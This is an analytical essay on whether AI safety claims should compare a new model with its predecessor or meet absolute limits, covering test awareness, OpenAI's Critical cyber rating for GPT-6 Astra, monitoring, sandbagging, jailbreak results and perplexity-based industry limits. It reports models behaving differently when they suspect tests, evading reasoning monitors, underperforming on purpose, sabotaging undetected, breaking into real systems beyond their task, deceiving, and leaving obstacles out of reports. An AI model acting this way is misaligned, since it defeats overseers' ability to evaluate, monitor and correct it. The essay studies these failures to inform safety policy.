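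An imperfect test can usually still compare two models. If it reveals only half of each model's misbehaviour, both scores are too low, but the ratio between them is still right. The ratio is wrong if the newer model recognises the test more often, because the test then misses a larger share of the newer model's misbehaviour.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could greatly affect these comparisons. Suppose a new model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and always behaves well when it does. A measured misbehaviour rate of 3.1% would then mean a rate of 31% in the scenarios it believes are real. If its predecessor never suspected a test and scored 39%, the measured rate would have fallen about twelvefold, but the rate in scenarios believed to be real would have fallen by only about a fifth. If suspicion has no effect on the model's behaviour, the measured figures are correct.

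Opus 5.5's result is some evidence for the more favourable reading. Its score was almost as low as Mythos 5.2's, though it expressed less suspicion, so a Claude model does not seem to need unusually strong suspicion to score low. But Opus 5.5 is a different model, and it may have scored well for a reason that does not apply to Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic could also compare the scenarios in which Mythos 5.2 mentioned a possible test with those in which it did not. Similar rates would be mildly reassuring but not conclusive, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as METR had warned in its review of the Opus 4 report. In March 2026, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 was over a related concern, whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough. If the tests missed some of Opus 4.6's misbehaviour, the baseline for Mythos Preview was uncertain as well.

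When a model can recognise tests, a good result is least informative if the model has dangerous goals, which is the case the tests are meant to catch. A model that has such goals and aims to keep them has a strong reason to behave differently in a test, while a model without them has little reason to do so.

Suspicion that a situation isn't real may also make a model look worse. In the four incidents with the faulty set-up, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and it broke into real systems. A model that believes nothing around it is real may be more careful because it thinks someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt. To correct a comparison between an old model and a new one, researchers would have to know which effect was stronger in each.

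## OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra: thresholds for new routes to harm

Anthropic chose ratings such as "low" after studying each model. OpenAI defines two capability levels in advance, High and Critical, and sets requirements for each. The Critical level covers capabilities that would open a new route to severe harm, and a model can reach it regardless of what its predecessor could do. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI classified as Critical.

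### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of AI capability that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A capability is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it brings a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" that has "no ready precedent". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capabilities as amplifying existing pathways to harm and Critical capabilities as introducing unprecedented ones.

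| Area | High: the model can | Critical: the model can |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a biological threat with lab equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal |
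| AI self-improvement | help OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would | fully automate AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

This distinction is close to the one between matched and unmatched capabilities, but its baseline is what already happens in the world, not what the developer's last model could do. A capability can be new to a developer's models without being new to the world. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. That model could presumably do things its predecessors could not, but skilled criminals were already doing them. State hackers have long found unknown flaws in well-defended systems, but OpenAI treats it as unprecedented for a model to do this across many systems without a person guiding it.

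Some thresholds still contain a comparison, but OpenAI's baselines are fixed at 2021 for weapons and 2024 for AI research, so small gains from one model to the next are counted together. If each of five successive models speeds up research by 20% over the one before, OpenAI has to count the total increase of about 150%.

### What each level requires

A High model needs safeguards before release and strong security while OpenAI develops it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This makes particular sense for hacking, because a model can do damage from inside the company's test environment. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it committed to halt development of any such model until it did. It also expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

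In May 2026, OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. When it assessed Astra that summer, it kept the wording of the Critical cyber threshold almost unchanged from 2025, and it required safeguards during development, for staff use and before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, a model now also has to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The company has also introduced safety cases.

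These duties apply once a model crosses an absolute threshold, even if the previous model was equally dangerous. OpenAI cannot offset a new route to cyberattacks by making the model safer in ordinary chat. Changes to an existing model, such as letting users retrain it or adding a significant new feature, can also require a new assessment because earlier reports may no longer apply.

The standard for the safeguards is vaguer. At both levels they must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the levels differ in when the safeguards have to start. The framework puts a figure on the severity of the harm but not on how probable it may remain. AI Lab Watch complained that this wording is almost meaningless, since sufficiently reducing the risk would be enough for any dangerous ability. A group of OpenAI's leaders called the Safety Advisory Group judges each case and makes a recommendation,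 and the company's leadership decides.

The framework also reintroduces comparison through an exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are demanding, but they would still allow the protection around a Critical model to depend partly on a competitor's. Like any weakening of safeguards to match a competitor, the exception is easier to justify for misuse than for accidents.

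### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI first warned on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, that were disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

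Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on a test called FrontierCyber, compared with 34 (15%) for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result helps show that Astra was a large step up, but it could not have settled the rating, because a model might solve two and a half times as many challenges as a weak predecessor and still be far from Critical. The expert attacks on hardened software are better evidence because they directly match what the threshold describes.

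### The safeguards for a Critical model

OpenAI set requirements for two routes to harm. The first was criminals using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or to attack well-defended targets from start to finish, which OpenAI had to robustly prevent. The second was Astra attacking someone without being asked. For this, OpenAI required a very high standard of alignment, as well as monitoring that could quickly contain harmful actions.

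The second danger had already occurred with other OpenAI models. In July 2026, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved and that the safeguards it then used in its public products would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. On 28 August, it restarted the large run it had paused.

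For internal use, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated it more strictly and monitored all its tool use. The monitoring system can page a person to stop a job. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. For the public release, OpenAI strengthened the model's refusals, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. More defenders were to get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

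OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after its first warning. It had set the threshold more than a year before Astra reached it, but in 2025 it put off specifying the matching safeguards. It then had to decide how much protection was enough while preparing Astra for release, when a company has the most reason to find the risk acceptable.

Much of the published evidence for the safeguards is comparative. In cyber tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got through therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If Astra's help with an attack is more than five times as harmful as Sol's, the expected harm from each attempt is still higher than before. OpenAI's other protections reduce that harm, but the comparison of refusals does not measure their effect.

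The choice of test can also make the newer model look better. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI explains that it used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacker models that had practised on earlier GPT models, so low scores for those earlier models are expected. OpenAI reduced the problem by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. This shows whether Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks, but it does not make the test equally hard for Astra and the earlier models.

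In another evaluation, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The launch announcement gave 48% for Sol in an evaluation of the same kind. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

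Astra did worse than Sol in one comparison, because OpenAI found it better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. This also matters for the absolute claim, because OpenAI relies on monitoring written reasoning to contain a misaligned model.

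### The test on a hardened network

The other half of the Critical threshold is the ability to attack well-defended targets when given a general goal. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the UK government's AI Security Institute published on 1 December 2026, is relevant to this ability. It describes the institute's hardest simulated company network so far. Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately plant a way in, and its security is stronger than that of the small network that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to break into, in April.

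EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, compromised the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 78% under the test's conditions.

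The attacks were also cheap. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The AI Security Institute put the model's median cost at $168.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the comparison still holds, because the newer models did something Sol could not. But the error weakens the evidence for what the newer models can do in absolute terms, because nobody knows how often they would have succeeded without it.

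Switching off the safeguards is appropriate when testing for a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what a model can do. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The result does not show how much of this ability a criminal could get from the public version. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

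A comparative limit would have been of little use here. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, so a model that was "no more dangerous than Sol" on this test would have had to fail every time too. Under its framework, OpenAI instead judges whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that succeeds.

### What OpenAI claimed for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The table paraphrases the card's main safety findings, as reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), and sorts them by type.

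| OpenAI's finding | Type |
|---|---|
| Both models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry | Absolute, about ability |
| GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, and GPT-6.2 Sol does not | Absolute, about ability |
| Both are the most capable models OpenAI has released for cybersecurity | Comparative, about ability |
| Both behave much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often leave known obstacles out of their reports | Comparative, about behaviour |
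| Jailbreak resistance got worse, so OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse | Comparative, about safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra | Comparative, about the evidence |
| GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests | Comparative, about safeguards |
| OpenAI has applied its strongest safeguards yet | Comparative, about safeguards |

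The absolute findings in the table concern ability, not risk. OpenAI came closest to an absolute safety claim with GPT-6 Astra when it said the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it did not state how much risk was acceptable.

Several of the comparative findings are unfavourable. If OpenAI had been required to show that GPT-6.2 Astra was no worse than its predecessor in any respect, it could not have released the model on this evidence. Its framework instead requires safeguards to be sufficient, and a safeguard can weaken somewhat and still be sufficient. The comparisons are still useful as warnings, because if each model evades monitoring a little better than the last, monitoring will eventually stop being sufficient, and an unchanged Critical rating will not show when that happens.

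Mowshowitz objected to the favourable comparison too. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already quite misaligned, so similar behaviour did not reassure him. He expected tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models improved, so he concluded that similar scores meant OpenAI was losing ground.

A model's greater awareness of tests can also undermine the thresholds. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on tests of High biological ability, and Mowshowitz wondered whether it had underperformed on purpose. OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement of ability as a lower bound. Where a model may be underperforming on purpose, the framework calls for better testing methods or a cautious upper estimate. But if OpenAI cannot tell that this is happening, it has no reason to use the upper estimate.

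### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the plan. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

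The model therefore failed a standard for behaviour that OpenAI itself had set. A Critical rating alone would not have stopped it, since GPT-6 Astra had one and was already on sale. "Company standards" could mean a fixed pass mark or a requirement to match GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had described raising its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face break-in and blocking internal use of models that failed its tests, which suggests a pass mark. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November also suggests this, because a rule against getting worse on any measure would have stopped that model too.

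OpenAI did release a different model from the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Terra. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers this model and includes tests of whether it respects warnings and leaves security systems alone. The safety record of a series is apparently a poor guide to the safety of each model in it.

### Agreed limits for the whole industry

OpenAI's thresholds bind only OpenAI, but in November 2026 its leaders proposed limits that all the major developers would share. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki wanted to base the limits on a measure called perplexity. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, called for developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI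 wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

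perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. An agreed limit might bar a developer from going below a perplexity of, say, 3.5 on a secret set of documents until it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. Developers would have to standardise the units, because models divide text into tokens differently.

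The measure takes little compute, gives a continuous score, and does not run out of difficult questions as ordinary benchmarks do. It also comes directly from the model's internal probabilities, so it would probably be harder for a model to underperform on purpose than on a hacking test.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure leaves out much of what makes models capable. He also thought it was easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

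Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer whose model had reached the perplexity limit could stop improving its predictions and keep adding this training, which would make the model more dangerous without changing its score. Since the limit applies only to models that predict well, a developer could also avoid it by training a model to predict certain text badly, which is much easier than cheating on a test that rewards high scores.

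Measuring models by computing power has a similar weakness. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A limit on computing power would have to fall every year to keep the permitted level of ability the same.

### Could one scale register a new ability?

An average can hide a large change in a small part of what it covers. Suppose one token in 10,000 in the test documents belongs to code that attacks other software. A new model predicts that code far better than its predecessor did, with a perplexity of 2 instead of 10, but predicts everything else equally well. If the predecessor's overall perplexity was 5, the new model's is about 4.9992. That difference is too small to notice, and a limit based on overall perplexity would not apply.

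A broader index of ability would have the same problem, because abilities do not all improve together. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber ability rose while some biology scores fell slightly. Even two tests of the same ability can show improvements of different sizes. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the share of FrontierCyber challenges solved rose from 15% to 38%, which looks like a large but ordinary improvement. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Breaking into a network takes many steps in a row, so a moderate gain at each step can produce an ability that was previously absent.

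Someone would also have to decide where to set the limits on a single scale, and nobody can know at what score a new ability will appear until a model has it. Developers could have measured GPT-6 Astra's perplexity and then set a limit there, but the next model to gain the same ability might do so at a different score, particularly if its developer used more reinforcement learning.

Altman and Brockman's proposal does not require the scale to identify new abilities, however. Its limits could restrict how far developers go before they pause to test their models, much as Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 used a fivefold increase in training episodes as a reason to reopen its conclusions. At each pause, testers could search for particular abilities, as OpenAI's experts did when they gave Astra a hardened browser to attack. The scale would only have to show when models become substantially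 more capable. Perplexity does that fairly well for a model's initial training on text but poorly for reinforcement learning, so a workable agreement would need at least a second measure for reinforcement learning, such as performance on long tasks that developers have not seen in advance.

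## Whether the comparison turns into an absolute standard

OpenAI does not require a Critical model to match its predecessor's risk. It asks whether the model's safeguards are sufficient. According to what may be called the collapse argument, any developer in that position has to do something similar, because a comparative standard turns into an absolute one when it meets an unmatched capability. The argument has five steps:

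1. A comparative safety claim needs two values, the new model's risk and the baseline's.
2. An unmatched capability opens a harm pathway on which the predecessor's risk is zero or unknown.
3. If the standard allows no increase over zero, the new model must carry no risk at all on that pathway, so the developer has to remove the capability.
4. If the standard allows some increase, the predecessor's record gives no basis for choosing how much, so the amount has to come from outside the comparison.
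5. A limit that comes from outside the comparison, and applies whatever the predecessor's risk was, is an absolute standard.

When the baseline is unknown rather than zero, a developer could use the highest value consistent with the old model's record. But this would allow the new model to be more dangerous the less people had used the old one. By the rule of three, a predecessor with no break-ins in a million uses has an upper limit of about three break-ins per million uses. If it had no break-ins in only a thousand uses, the limit would be about three per thousand.

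### Offsetting the new risk

Step 3 assumes that the standard applies to each pathway separately. Someone who cares only about total harm can reject that assumption. A large enough fall in phishing can then make up for new harm from break-ins, and nobody has to set a limit on break-ins. The developer does need weights to compare the two harms, but these aren't a limit, because the harm they allow from break-ins depends on how far phishing falls.

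Ziosi and colleagues note that risk managers in other fields already accept such offsets. Some researchers would count other benefits too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), summarising a meeting on risk tiers, reported that the benefits of advanced AI may outweigh some increases in risk but are still too hard to estimate for a reasonable comparison.

With offsetting, a comparative standard can still apply to a model with a new pathway to harm, without a fixed limit. But a developer can offset new harm only by reducing the harm its previous model caused, so the new harm can never exceed that amount. This gives a developer with a worse record more room for new dangers. If the previous model caused 100 units of harm a year, the new one could add up to 100 units of a new kind, compared with at most 2 if the previous model caused 2. A regulator who wants to prevent this has to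 cap the new harm directly.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call intolerable risks "absolute" and argue that no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. Below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing risks against benefits. Who bears the harm also matters. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* that people judge a danger differently depending on whether those who take it for profit endanger themselves or others, even if the expected harm is the same.

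Offsetting also requires an estimate of the new harm. Chen and colleagues propose measuring only the difference in risk between two systems, but this is no easier than measuring the new system's risk outright when the older system has no risk on that pathway, because the two quantities are then the same. The developer therefore has to do the hardest part of an absolute assessment even if no absolute limit applies.

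### Finding another baseline

A capability that no earlier model had may still have a baseline in the outside world, such as the harm that human hackers already cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* therefore starts by estimating the risk without language models, using the past frequency of attacks, incident reports and expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to nine attack scenarios. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. Across the scenarios, AI increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack.

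The paper warns against using its exact figures for decisions, but even if they were accurate, they would not refute the collapse argument. AI added some risk in seven scenarios, so a rule against any added risk would have barred its release. A rule that allowed some added risk would have had to specify how much. The outside baseline removes the zero from step 2, but steps 3 and 4 then apply to the increase over that baseline.

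Raman and colleagues suggest where to draw that line. They would tolerate detectable increases, such as a 10% gain on a single measure like accuracy, but would do more testing when they occur. They would set the limit near a "substantial" increase, which they define loosely as more than a detectable one. The proposal is sensible, but the line comes from their judgement about what matters, and a different baseline would not have provided it.

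Some pathways have no outside baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* makes an exception for loss of control, since without an AI system there is nothing to lose control of. Williams and colleagues mention a similar distinction in biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, another laboratory may add relatively little risk, whereas work on a novel pathogen creates a risk that regulators are more likely to find unacceptable.

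A baseline that includes other companies' models also makes a new capability look old as soon as a second company's model has it. This is one way total risk could climb while each model looks safe, a danger Alaga and Chen describe in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies' habit of measuring themselves against competitors may encourage a false sense of safety.

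Under Meta's 2025 safety framework, a dangerous capability could stop counting as critical once more than one model had it. As Williams and colleagues describe the framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Once two companies have released equally capable models, attackers can use either, so neither is necessary for the catastrophe. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who gets mesothelioma, a cancer, after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all five liable.

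Raman and colleagues are most concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. They argue that risk could grow exponentially if each release becomes the baseline for the next. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about risk factors, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation requires an absolute judgement about what level of risk is "unacceptably high".

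Marginal risk remains useful for new capabilities despite these criticisms. It separates abilities that are only new to one developer from those that give attackers something they lacked. Williams and colleagues consider it sensible in general and object mainly to using competitors as the baseline.

The comparison can also determine how much testing a model needs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, requires the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for an open-weight model that surpasses the best closed models. A model that equals them gets standard tests, and one well below them gets lighter treatment. Developers must also retest the affected parts of a model after a material change in its tool use or its abilities as an agent. Separate "red lines"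 define unacceptable outcomes, so nobody has to derive a safety limit from the comparison.

### Inheriting a limit from the predecessor

People who let a company sell the old model evidently tolerated some level of risk. A regulator could hold the new model's new pathways to that level instead of inventing a limit, in line with the protection reading of "no less safe". European railway law offers some support for this idea. It lets a company use an existing system as a reference only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval today (European Union, 2013).

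People can accept a risk only if they know about it. Anyone who was satisfied with Opus 4.6's record in the spring of 2026 did not yet know about the unauthorised access that Anthropic discovered in August.

Even informed acceptance may not carry over to a new danger. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a "sheer size fallacy", the argument that people should accept a risk because it is smaller than one they already accept. According to excerpts that Curry (2013) published on a climate blog, Hansson objects that people usually accept a risk as part of a package that includes benefits. Comparing two risks can settle a decision only if they are alternatives in that decision, which a pesticide and a lightning strike are not.

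An old model and its successor are often alternatives, since a developer can keep selling the old one or replace it with the new one. Hansson's objection is therefore fairly weak against a comparison of two whole models, but much stronger against moving a limit from one pathway to another. People may tolerate some phishing because the same model helps them write their own emails, but a regulator can infer very little from this about how many break-ins at hospitals they would tolerate.

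A limit is safer to inherit if somebody set it knowingly, as with the accuracy targets for IDx-DR, the software that detects diabetic eye disease. But those targets were absolute. Inheriting a limit still relies on an absolute judgement, though people can make that judgement earlier, before a company has a finished product it wants to sell.

### An absolute test for the new part only

A developer could accept the collapse argument but confine it to the new pathway, keeping the comparison for everything else. The European Union's railway regulation divides the work in roughly this way. The company lists the hazards of its new system and deals with each one:

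- If a recognised code of practice or a similar existing system covers the hazard, the risk counts as acceptable.
- If the new system differs from the existing one, the company must show that it is at least as safe or find additional safety measures.
- If neither a code nor an existing system covers the hazard, the company must estimate the risk and judge it by criteria from European or national law.

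The company doesn't have to repeat the estimate for hazards it has already dealt with, which saves work and lets it focus on new ones. For AI, a developer would assess the risk of breaking into networks against an absolute standard and the risk of phishing by comparison with the old model.

The method depends on separating the hazards, but a new ability can make an old one more dangerous, as autonomy does with a model's knowledge. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how quickly AI's role in cyberattacks grew during 2025. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, while still directing much of the operation. By November, Anthropic had uncovered a Chinese state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself.

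In an invented example, an old model can explain how to exploit known software flaws but cannot operate a computer. Each year 1,000 criminals ask it for help, but only 20 have the skill to use its answers. Each of them attacks one target and causes 0.1 units of harm, for a total of 2 units. The new model has the same knowledge but can work alone for hours. This lets 200 of the criminals use it, and each attacks five targets. With the same harm per target, the total rises to 100 units.

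The developer compares the two models' knowledge, finds no difference and assumes the old 2 units still apply. It then gives the new model an absolute test of autonomy on ordinary software projects and finds a risk of accidents, such as deleting the wrong files, that adds 1 unit a year. The developer adds the two figures and expects 3 units of harm, but the true total is 101. The other 98 units come from combining knowledge with autonomy, which neither test covers.

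This also makes it hard to give each ability its own limit. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and regulating AI risk, sets a "risk budget" for each component of an AI system. It treats risk as something that can change with the conditions of use, which fits the example well. But a regulator who set separate budgets for knowledge and autonomy would have trouble dividing the 98 units between them, since removing either ability would eliminate all 98.

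Developers can repair the method by giving an absolute test to every old pathway that the new ability affects. The European railway rule leads to a similar result, because it requires a reference system to have similar functions and interfaces and to work under similar conditions. A model that only answers questions would be a poor reference for one that acts by itself. How much of the comparison remains depends on the ability. A model that learns to compose music could keep nearly all of its old comparisons, but one that gains autonomy would keep very few, because autonomy affects so many tasks.

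### Who decides, what follows and whether comparison returns

The cases differ in how they deal with a new feature:

| Case | Who declares it new | What assessment follows | Does comparison resume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | FDA, before sale | De Novo classification or premarket approval | Yes after De Novo; after premarket approval, if FDA reclassifies the device type |
| US nuclear plants | The operator, subject to inspection | NRC review of a licence amendment | Yes, with the modified plant as the baseline |
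| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA oversight | No special review of MCAS | It never stopped |
| Waymo's school-bus fault | NHTSA and Waymo, after incidents | Defect investigation and recall | It continues alongside |
| EU Code | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Full assessment, normally with outside evaluators | Yes, if the new model qualifies as a reference |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, with some outside review | A revised or new risk report | Yes, as evidence |
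| OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI | A judgement on whether safeguards are sufficient | As evidence, or through the exception for competitors |

Only the FDA, the American medical regulator, makes the decision itself before the product goes on sale. In most of the other cases the company makes the first judgement, and it has a reason to call a feature familiar, because a new one adds cost and delay. The European railway rule leaves the analysis to the company but requires an independent body to check it. AI regulators could copy this arrangement even if they lack the staff to assess every model themselves.

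When someone declares a feature new, the assessment that follows is rarely absolute in the strict sense, because it usually states no maximum risk. Developers and regulators have mostly replaced the comparison with a judgement about whether a standard such as FDA's "reasonable assurance" or OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" has been met. Step 5 of the collapse argument therefore describes practice poorly.

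Such a judgement can take account of benefits and of uncertainties that a single figure might hide. But outsiders cannot easily check it, or tell whether the next decision applies the same standard. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks focus on individual risks and often omit how to combine them. It is unclear, for instance, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

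In most of these cases, the direct assessment only interrupts the comparison, because the newly assessed product can become the next baseline. Small increases in risk could then add up again. To prevent this, the railway regulation (European Union, 2013) requires companies to judge each change together with all earlier safety-related changes to the same part since the last full risk assessment. An AI developer could similarly compare each new model with the last one it fully assessed, even if it has released several others since.

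### New in kind or more of the same

The collapse argument assumes that people can tell when a capability is new, but developers draw the line in different places. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking requires a model to work without human help. In the policies that Jackson and colleagues compared, a model crossed one of the lines set by Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, if it made new software flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find. One of Meta's scenarios involved automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. A model that made an expert's search 12 times cheaper, but always needed the expert, would cross Magic's line without being Critical under OpenAI's policy.

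Tests can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has about a 94% chance of failing all 12 runs of a hacking test. If each attempt cost $168, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network, an attacker using this model would pay an average of $33,600 per success. With a model that almost always succeeds, the attacker would pay little more than $168. Testers would report a new ability, although attackers could already get the same result from the weaker model at about 200 times the price.

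Some differences in kind are real, though. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in each attack, and people do the rest. The same number of people can then carry out 1/(1 − s) times as many attacks as they could without AI. That is five times as many if AI does 80% of the work, ten times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. At 100%, the number of people no longer limits the number of attacks, although computing power and the supply of targets still do. A defence that relied on skilled attackers being scarce would then fail, even if AI's share had risen smoothly and no test had shown a jump.

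Whether people call a capability new therefore depends partly on their tests and categories. A developer doesn't have to decide what counts as a new kind of capability to investigate whether this one removes something that used to prevent harm, which is a fact about the model and the world around it. The developer can ask what kept harm on a pathway low before, such as the old model's unreliability or the attacker's need for skilled helpers, and whether the new model changes that.

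The shift from a comparative to an absolute standard is gradual too. Suppose the new model's risk may not exceed B + d, where B is the predecessor's risk and d is a fixed margin that doesn't depend on the predecessor. The margin's share of the limit is then d/(B + d). With a margin of 1 unit, that share is about 9% when the predecessor causes 10 units of harm, 50% when it causes 1 unit, and 99% when it causes 0.01. The share reaches 100% only when the predecessor causes no harm, but the difference between 99% and 100% hardly matters in practice. A regulator who compares a new model with one that hardly ever caused a certain harm is therefore already setting a nearly absolute limit, and should choose the margin with that in mind.
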